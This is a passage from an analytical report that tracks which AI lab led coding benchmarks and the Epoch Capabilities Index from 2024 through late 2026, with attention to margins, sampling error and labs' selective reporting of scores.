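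The evidence for OpenAI's return to first place in April is stronger. OpenAI ran o3 on 477 tasks, leaving out 23 that didn't work on its systems. Even if o3 had failed all 23, it would have scored 65.9%, still above 62.3%. That is lower than Anthropic's 70.3%, but Anthropic used several attempts to get that score.

Labs also released models that did not come close to the record. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported major gains in coding, but the model's score of 54.6% was well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier score. Counting only record-setters leaves out such models, which may matter more to developers who want speed or a low price.

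OpenAI extended its lead on 16 May with codex-1, a version of o3 that it had trained further on real coding tasks and used in its Codex agent. Codex-1 held first place for six days.

Claude Sonnet 4 then passed OpenAI's reasoning model by three tasks in 500, scoring 72.7%. Opus 4, the larger and more expensive of the two new Claude models, scored 72.5%. Anthropic got both results without extended thinking (a separate reasoning phase) and with a simpler harness, which no longer included a planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used. Anthropic put more emphasis on how long the models could keep working. Rakuten, a Japanese customer, had Opus 4 restructure an open-source project on its own for seven hours. SWE-bench Verified barely tests that ability because its tasks are short repairs.

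### One attempt or several

Comparing only single attempts makes a large difference in 2025, because Anthropic often published a second, higher score that it got by selecting among several attempts. Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% this way in May. No OpenAI model matched that score by the end of the year, although GPT-5.2 came within 0.2 points in December with a single attempt.

Comparing each lab's highest published score would therefore give a very different sequence of leaders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 70.3%, would have stayed ahead of o3, and codex-1 would have given OpenAI the lead for six days in May. Anthropic would then have led from 22 May to the end of the year. *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Agent SDK* compared highest scores in this way when it reported that Sonnet 4.5's 82% had beaten the "previous leaders", Sonnet 4 at 80.2% and Opus 4.1 at 79.4%. It did not include GPT-5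 among them because OpenAI had announced only a single-attempt score.

Google published scores for single and multiple attempts side by side. Using several attempts added 7.6 points to the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.5 for Sonnet 4 and 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5. Each of these gains is larger than any lead in the table after May 2025. Google DeepMind also warns that the scores it quotes for rivals come from different harnesses.

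### Two days in August 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), reported 74.5% and promised substantially larger improvements within weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for GPT-5 by releasing its upgraded Claude Opus 4.1 model* called the score a record, about five points above OpenAI's o-series. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) claimed the state of the art with 74.9%.

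GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only 0.4 points apart, and the two labs had tested them on different sets of tasks. Anthropic used all 500 tasks, so Opus 4.1 solved about 372. OpenAI used a fixed set of 477, according to *Introducing GPT‑5*, so GPT-5 solved about 357.

The result on the full benchmark depends on the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out. GPT-5 would have scored 71.4% if it had failed them all and 76.0% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve at least 16 to beat Opus 4.1. At its average success rate it would have solved about 17, so the published scores are too close to show which model was better. On OpenAI's 477 tasks, Opus 4.1 could have scored anywhere from about 73% to 78%.

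OpenAI later got the remaining 23 tasks to run and reported 72.8% for GPT-5 on all 500. That would mean GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23, unless it also did worse on the others in the new run. With this score, GPT-5 would never have taken the lead, and Anthropic would have held first place for 181 days, from 22 May to 19 November, instead of losing it for 53 days in the middle.

The table keeps GPT-5's original score because it is the one developers saw in August. The corrected comparison is better, and it favours Opus 4.1 by 1.7 points, though even that gap is well within sampling error.

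### Three launches in a week

Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the record to 77.2% on 29 September. Anthropic again stressed endurance, saying the model could stay focused on a complex task for more than 30 hours.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. It scored 76.2%, a point below the record, so Google had still never led. But this was the biggest improvement by any of the three labs in the second half of the year. In the spring, Google had been a clear third, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-attempt score about 13 points below Sonnet 4's.

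OpenAI took first place the next day with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which scored 77.9%. Long coding sessions eventually exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so OpenAI trained this model to condense its history when it reaches the limit and keep working. OpenAI said it had seen the model work on one task for more than 24 hours. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%.

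OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December and scored 80.0%. Opus 4.5 ended the year in first place by 0.9 points, and GPT-5.2 would have passed it by solving five more tasks.

### Whether the leader pulled away

The first of the four tests from economic theory is how often the lab in first place also sets the next record. The incumbent set only two of the eleven records that followed the October 2024 one, with codex-1 and Opus 4.1. If the labs had set these same records in random order, the incumbent would have set between four and five on average. This suggests leapfrogging rather than runaway competition, but only weakly, since chance would produce a result this low about one time in eight, and removing GPT-5's record changes the count to three out of ten. Staggered release schedules may also explain part of the pattern.

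Leads did not grow longer either. Counted by firm, they lasted 90, 11, 24, 51, 36, 77, 53, 51 and 5 days, and a tenth was still running after 37 days. The early changes of leader also happened in different ways. Over the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI and DeepSeek caught up with Anthropic before Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved ahead, as the step-by-step model would predict. In April 2025, OpenAI went from 13 points behind to almost seven ahead with o3, if it is compared with o3-mini, the model it replaced at the top of OpenAI's range.

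Margins shrank from 7.7 and 13.0 percentage points in the first months to 3.0 or less after May 2025, partly because fewer unsolved tasks remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 13% fewer tasks than o1-preview in October 2024, and Opus 4.5 failed on 14% fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

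## Scores the labs reported in 2026

In 2025 every lab that took first place in coding reported a score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published no SWE-bench Verified score with its main coding launches in the first half of 2026, and by September its launch table included no version of SWE-bench. Anthropic kept first place on SWE-bench Verified from November 2025 until at least June 2026. That is the longest lead any lab has held on the benchmark, but for more than two months of it OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on two other tests.

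One of those tests is SWE-bench Pro, a similar but harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. Its 731 tasks come from actively maintained projects and involve changes to several files. The table gives the labs' own scores on both benchmarks, many of them collected by AI Stats and, for the later models, by R&D World (2026).

| Model | Lab | Released in 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
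| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February | none | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March | none | 57.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April (restricted) | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 16 April | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | none | 58.6% |
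| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | before 9 June | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 95.0% | 80.0% |

### Two launches on 5 February

Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, and each claimed a coding record. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether an agent can finish multi-step jobs from a command line. ITPro's *Anthropic reveals Claude Opus 4.6* gives the score as 65.4%. That was 1.4 points above GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had called state of the art in December.

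GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench, ending Anthropic's lead after less than a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* called the 12-point gap significant by current standards. Developers with a paid ChatGPT plan could use the model in Codex immediately, but OpenAI had not yet offered it to other companies through its API.

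OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) also claimed an industry high on SWE-bench Pro. This record was much weaker, because the model scored 56.8% against 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of three tasks in 731. At these scores, the standard error of a resolve rate on SWE-bench Pro is about 1.8 points, so two models need to differ by three or four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, even if pairing their results by task reduces the error as much as it does on SWE-bench Verified.

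Neither launch raised the record on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 80.8% for Opus 4.6, effectively tied with Opus 4.5, which had scored a tenth of a point higher in November. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.6 Review 2026*, still called the model the new SWE-bench leader. In Epoch AI's own runs, Opus 4.6 scored two points higher than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic and OpenAI each left out the benchmark on which they looked worse. The contents list of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has entries for SWE-bench Verified, a multilingual version and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but none for SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *SWE-bench* page, which compares it with the later Mythos Preview. OpenAI published no SWE-bench Verified score. It said that SWE-bench Pro covers four programming languages instead of one and is harder to contaminate. Those are good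 reasons to switch, but GPT-5.2 had also finished 2025 in second place on SWE-bench Verified.

### SWE-bench Pro changes hands in April

OpenAI had led SWE-bench Pro since it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and it extended its lead on 5 March with GPT-5.4, which scored 57.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, below the 77.3% of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* included both figures, though the comparison was unfavorable to the new model. Its tables listed no rival models.

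OpenAI's closest rival on SWE-bench Pro that month was MiniMax, a Chinese lab, which had reported 55.4% for its M2.5 model in February. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 56.6% on 1 April. OpenAI was in first place for 126 days, but its lead was within sampling error for most of that time.

Anthropic ended that spell on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3%, 6.6 points above GPT-5.4. A third lab may have held first place briefly in between. AI Stats credits GLM 5.1, from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, with 58.4% but gives no release date. (The site also credits GPT-5 Pro, from August 2025, with 57.7%, but it inferred that number from GPT-5.4's score, so it is no evidence of an earlier OpenAI record.)

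OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later and reported a score of 58.6%, well below that of Opus 4.7. Anthropic then raised its own record to 69.2% with Opus 4.8 and to 80.0% with Fable 5.

### Whether Anthropic led SWE-bench Verified by default

CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* lists eight milestones on SWE-bench Verified and puts Claude first at all of them. This is wrong for 2025, when OpenAI set five records, but it matches the scores published in the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether Claude would have kept the record if OpenAI had continued to publish its scores.

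Anthropic might well not have held first place on SWE-bench Verified from 5 February to 16 April if OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5.3-Codex. The record during those 70 days was still Opus 4.5's 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had finished 2025 at 80.0%, five tasks short of passing it. GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2 by 1.2 points on SWE-bench Pro, and the same improvement on SWE-bench Verified would have given it 81.2% and first place. This is a guess, because differences between models on one benchmark don't carry over neatly to another. GPT-5.2, for example, beat Opus 4.5 by 3.6 points on SWE-bench Pro but trailed it by 0.9 on SWE-bench Verified.

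Opus 4.7 changed that with a score of 87.6%. To match it, OpenAI would have needed to gain 7.6 points over GPT-5.2, but on SWE-bench Pro it gained only three points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI did report scores, is also statistically significant by the usual test from Opus 4.7 onward. The later part of Anthropic's run in the lead is therefore probably genuine, although the size of the lead is uncertain. In June, Fable 5 led by 14.4 points, but the runners-up were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was nearly four months old, and DeepSeek's best model, both at 80.6%.

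The ranking isn't independently verified either. In June, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 99 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic held the top three places, and the developers had reported all 99 scores themselves.

Fable 5 scored 95.0%, leaving only 25 of the 500 tasks unsolved and little room for later models to show improvement.

### Mythos Preview, a lead without a public model

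The year's largest jump in scores came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model most developers could not use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced it on 7 April, along with a plan to use it to find security flaws before attackers could. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside organisations as launch partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and its rival Google, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It said it had no plans to release the model generally and wanted first to develop safeguards and try them on a less dangerous Opus model.

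Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro. It scored 87.3% to Opus 4.6's 77.8% on the multilingual version, and 59.0% to 27.1% on a version whose bug reports include screenshots. Anthropic averaged five trials at its highest effort setting. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 82% for Mythos Preview and lists GPT-5.4 as next best at 75.1%. But GPT-5.3-Codex had scored higher than GPT-5.4, so Mythos Preview led OpenAI's best model by about 4.7 points instead of 6.9.

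Counting restricted models would change the history as follows.

| Test | Public models only | Restricted models included |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic leads throughout; the record stays at 80.9% until 16 April | Anthropic leads throughout; the record reaches 93.9% on 7 April |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI leads until 16 April, then Anthropic by 6.6 points | OpenAI leads until 7 April, then Anthropic by about 20 points |
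| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenAI still leads in early April | Anthropic takes first place from OpenAI on 7 April |

The effect on who led is smaller than the size of the jump suggests. The leading firm never changes on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro starts nine days sooner, but the margins change far more. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would also no longer count as record-setters, because both scored below a model Anthropic had already built.

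Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before the public could use a comparable model, as OpenAI had done with o3 in December 2024, but the wait was 63 days instead of 117. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from judging its safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. That version, Fable 5, scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, whereas the released o3 had scored slightly lower than its own preview.

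OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the year because it could attack computer systems, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI published no coding scores for Astra in the spring, so a comparison that includes restricted models can count Anthropic's Mythos Preview but not Astra.

### Fable 5, with and without safeguards

Fable 5, which anyone could use from 9 June, differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about topics such as cybersecurity or biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

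Reports of the launch often mixed up the two models' scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but R&D World's side-by-side table lists 80.3% as Mythos 5's score and 80.0% as Fable 5's. The error makes little difference to the comparison with GPT-5.5, which is more than 21 points behind both models on this test.

Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Fable 5 scored 84.3% because safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its trials and passed the work to Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own Codex harness, so Fable 5, the model the public could use, led it by 0.9 points. CodingFleet's review gives Fable 5's lead as 4.6 points, which is actually Mythos 5's lead.

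Then Anthropic withdrew both models. A notice on its launch page apologised for suspending access, and a later one announced that the models were available again. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to US government directives. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model during the suspension, still led GPT-5.5 by 10.6 points on SWE-bench Pro and kept first place on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 0.7 points behind GPT-5.5, so OpenAI regained first place there for as long as GPT-5.5 was the top-scoring model.

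Up to this point, the results on SWE-bench Pro look more like runaway competition than anything in 2025. The lab already in first place set four of the five records between February and June. If the labs had set the same records in random order, starting from GPT-5.2-Codex in December, the lab in first place would have set about two on average, and four or more about one time in ten. Anthropic's margin also grew from 6.6 points in April to 21.4 in June. Opus 4.7 failed on 16% fewer tasks than OpenAI's best model in April, and Fable 5 failed on 52% fewer in June, so the position of the scores on the scale does not explain the growth.

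### A different test at each launch

The labs then moved to other tests, so later launches don't show whether that gap kept growing. The table lists a coding result that each lab put forward and what the comparison left out. For the last launch, it instead lists a test of general professional work, which OpenAI emphasised more than its coding scores.

| Launch | Result put forward | Missing from the comparison |
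|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 65.4% | SWE-bench Pro, on which OpenAI led |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | SWE-bench Pro, 56.8%; Terminal-Bench 2.0, 77.3% | All rival models; SWE-bench Verified |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | SWE-bench Pro, 57.7% | All rival models; SWE-bench Verified |
| Fable 5, 9 June | FrontierCode, highest score | A SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not published |
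| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.9% | Every version of SWE-bench |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | FrontierCode 2.0, 49.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon above medium effort |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Agents' Last Exam, 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 | Nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model |

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It tests whether a model's solution to a difficult task would also meet the standards of a well-maintained codebase.

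Terminal-Bench's tasks changed between versions in 2026. The labs reported scores on version 2.0 in February, 2.1 in June, 3.0 over the summer and 4.0 in September. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Because a model has no score on a new version until somebody runs it again, a lab's lead on Terminal-Bench cannot last longer than the version it was measured on.

Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from the other developers' publications or from public leaderboards and runs only some of the tests itself, which is another weakness of those scores. For example, GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench result comes from running the model in OpenAI's own harness.

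### OpenAI catches up in September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 over the summer, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 took first place on Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 43.5%. Fable 5.1 followed.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day Latent.Space published *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an early test of the model. Only selected organisations could use it that day, and paying ChatGPT users got access over the following days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the best for software engineering to date. These scores, in per cent, come from OpenAI's coding table, which this time included rivals.

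| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 19.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own) | 63.9 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 50.3 | – | – |

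On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI went from 18.5 points behind Fable 5.1 to 2.1 points ahead in a single release, which economists would call leapfrogging. The rest of OpenAI's table supports a weaker claim than the company made. Fable 5, by then three months old, had the highest score on both parts of FrontierCode, 0.4 and 0.2 points above OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also led the only outside index of coding agents in the table. Astra's largest margin over the best Claude score was 6.1 points, on a database migration test that OpenAI built and ran itself.

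OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with added instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files and unrelated changes. Astra receives similar instructions in Codex, and OpenAI says it did not tune these for the benchmark. But they are close to what FrontierCode rewards and may have raised Astra's scores, which makes the scores harder to compare with Claude's.

OpenAI also reported each model's highest score across effort settings. Picking the highest of several noisy results raises a score slightly, and more so for models tested at more settings.

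Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on three of the five tests, so a new version number is a poor guide to coding ability. A lab's best model on a given test may be one it has already replaced.

### The October gap and the November launches

OpenAI had planned to follow Astra within weeks with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped the October release after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. It published no coding scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so this report cannot credit that model with even a restricted lead.

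The decision still affected the race, because GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's strongest public model for about 75 days. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 by early October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as one model with two levels of safeguards, the same arrangement as in June. Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) counts fourteen benchmarks in the launch table. Fable 5.2 scored 6.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, and a finished GPT-6.1 Astra might have narrowed that margin.

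OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's main claim was about Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was therefore about 0.3 points behind even GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, on that test.

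For coding, OpenAI compared its two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with each other. Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. This comparison does not establish whether Astra passed Fable 5.2's 49.1%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the outside tester Artificial Analysis, still ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on a general index.

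### Where Google and Meta came close

In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, two tasks short of the record of 80.9% held by Anthropic's Opus 4.5. OpenAI no longer reported scores on the benchmark, which left Google as the only one of Anthropic's two main rivals still doing so. Opus 4.7 widened Anthropic's lead eight weeks later.

Google has a claim to one lead. In OpenAI's September table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE v1.1, another test of software engineering, and Opus 5 scored 73.7%. That put Google's model first among those in the table until Astra scored 74.1%. The tenth of a point between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 is effectively a tie, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came last on the three other tests for which OpenAI listed its score. But Flash is the name Google gives its faster and cheaper models, and on DeepSWE this one matched the most capable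 models of two rivals.

Meta had no comparable result. It released Muse Spark on 8 April, a day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and reported 52.4% on SWE-bench Pro. That was about level with Opus 4.5 from the previous November and 5.3 points below GPT-5.4. Meta's later models competed on speed and price. Latent.Space's testers called Astra the best model that was both fast and capable, except for Muse Spark 1.3. In November, Artificial Analysis found that only three labs, including Meta, had models that gave the best general performance for their cost.

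## Independent indices and how long each lead lasted

OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026 and later dropped SWE-bench Pro, so neither test gives a continuous record of which lab led. An index that pools many benchmarks can still track the lead when a lab stops reporting one of them. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI held first place for 596 of the 635 days between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. Google held it for the other 39 days, and Anthropic never did. However, the index also covers mathematics and other subjects, and the evidence on software alone favours Anthropic.

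### How models and benchmarks share a scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. A plain average would mislead, because labs and testers run different models on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would look better than it is. The index instead estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links the two:

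predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 88%. Between 170 and 175, the predicted score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so a benchmark that models have nearly solved gives little information about which of two strong models is better.

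If several models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare a recent model tested only on the new benchmark with an older model tested only on the old one.

Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals roughly 26 days of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. By that rule, a model with a two-point lead could handle tasks about a third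 longer than its rival's.

A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Some of these come from the labs, which may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model did well. But a lab that trains its models to do well on popular benchmarks can still get them higher scores than they deserve.

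### How long each model led

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported this on 8 July, and the accompanying analysis lists the next longest leads as OpenAI's o1 at 98 days, o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Leads on SWE-bench Verified were shorter, with a median of 30 days for the 11 that ended between October 2024 and the end of 2025.

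GPT-4's lead may have been longer or shorter than 352 days, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, OpenAI would have led without a break for 464 days, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived on 20 June 2024.

Epoch AI worked out these leads in retrospect, using all the results available by the summer of 2026. They show which model now appears to have been best at each date, though developers at the time may have thought differently.

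### The record counted by firm

Epoch AI also published a list of record-setters from the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. It uses scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column gives each model's margin on release day over the best model from any other lab.

| Model | Lab | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
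| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
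| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

Counting leads by firm merges 13 short ones into a few long ones. OpenAI led for 200 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, then retook the lead after 16 days and kept it for another 216. Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, and OpenAI's next lead lasted 180 days. Google never held first place for as long as four weeks during these 21 months.

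In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the average rate. But Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook it after 47 days. Anthropic's best score had risen by 6.5 points in less than two months.

Later announcements extend the list to December 2026, although with less certainty.

| Lab in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
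| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | about 86 |
| OpenAI | early September 2026 | at most about 67 |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 26 by 5 December, if still ahead |

OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. That is eight points above Astra's September score. None of the 12 records after o1-mini's had raised the index by more than 6.0 points. Some of the increase may come from recalculation between September and November.

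OpenAI's autumn lead on the ECI may have ended before Fable 5.2 came out. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon were both released before it and scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a separate general index from Artificial Analysis, so either could have taken first place on the ECI too.

The latest lead is also uncertain, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these as the top two models on the ECI. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first on its own index, which makes it more likely that Anthropic still leads. Hong also tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

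Firm-level leads did not lengthen over this period, although they should have if one lab were pulling away from the others. OpenAI's three long spells in the lead were about equal in length, and the two most recent completed leads each lasted less than three months.

### How far to trust the dates

Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, so a model's position can change long after its release. In the data behind the July finding, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Fable 5 had 161.00, so OpenAI led. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71 and Fable 5 had 162.48. Anthropic's lead from 9 June therefore appears only in the September version of the index. Release dates can change too. Epoch AI's July analysis implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 25 March 2025, the day Google announced it, while the September table uses 31 March. The earlier date would shorten OpenAI's first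 spell to 194 days and lengthen Google's to 22.

The 90% intervals are wide compared with most margins. The lead passed from one lab to another five times between March 2025 and June 2026, and each time the new leader's interval overlapped with the old leader's. This overlap often makes the exact date of the change uncertain, although it does not mean that the two models are equal.

The evidence for OpenAI's lead was stronger at two other times. After o1 came out in December 2024, its whole interval was above every rival's until Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 69 days later. GPT-5.5 Pro's whole interval was also above every rival's for 35 days in the spring of 2026, until Claude Opus 4.8 came out.

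Five of OpenAI's ten records came from "Pro" models such as GPT-5.2 Pro. Excluding them doesn't change which firm led on any date, because OpenAI's standard models would have taken the lead on the same days, but it does change some margins. GPT-5.2 would have passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.25 points instead of 2.0, and Fable 5 would have led OpenAI's best model by 3.8 points instead of 0.8.

Counting restricted models makes a bigger difference. Anthropic would probably have taken first place on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months earlier than it did. Epoch AI has scored an early version of that model on cybersecurity but not on the general index. However, Fable 5, which did only slightly better than Mythos Preview on software tests, scores 3.9 points more on the index than GPT-5.4 Pro, the public leader on 7 April. The release of GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later would have brought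 the two labs close to a tie.

### Whether leading helped OpenAI set the next record

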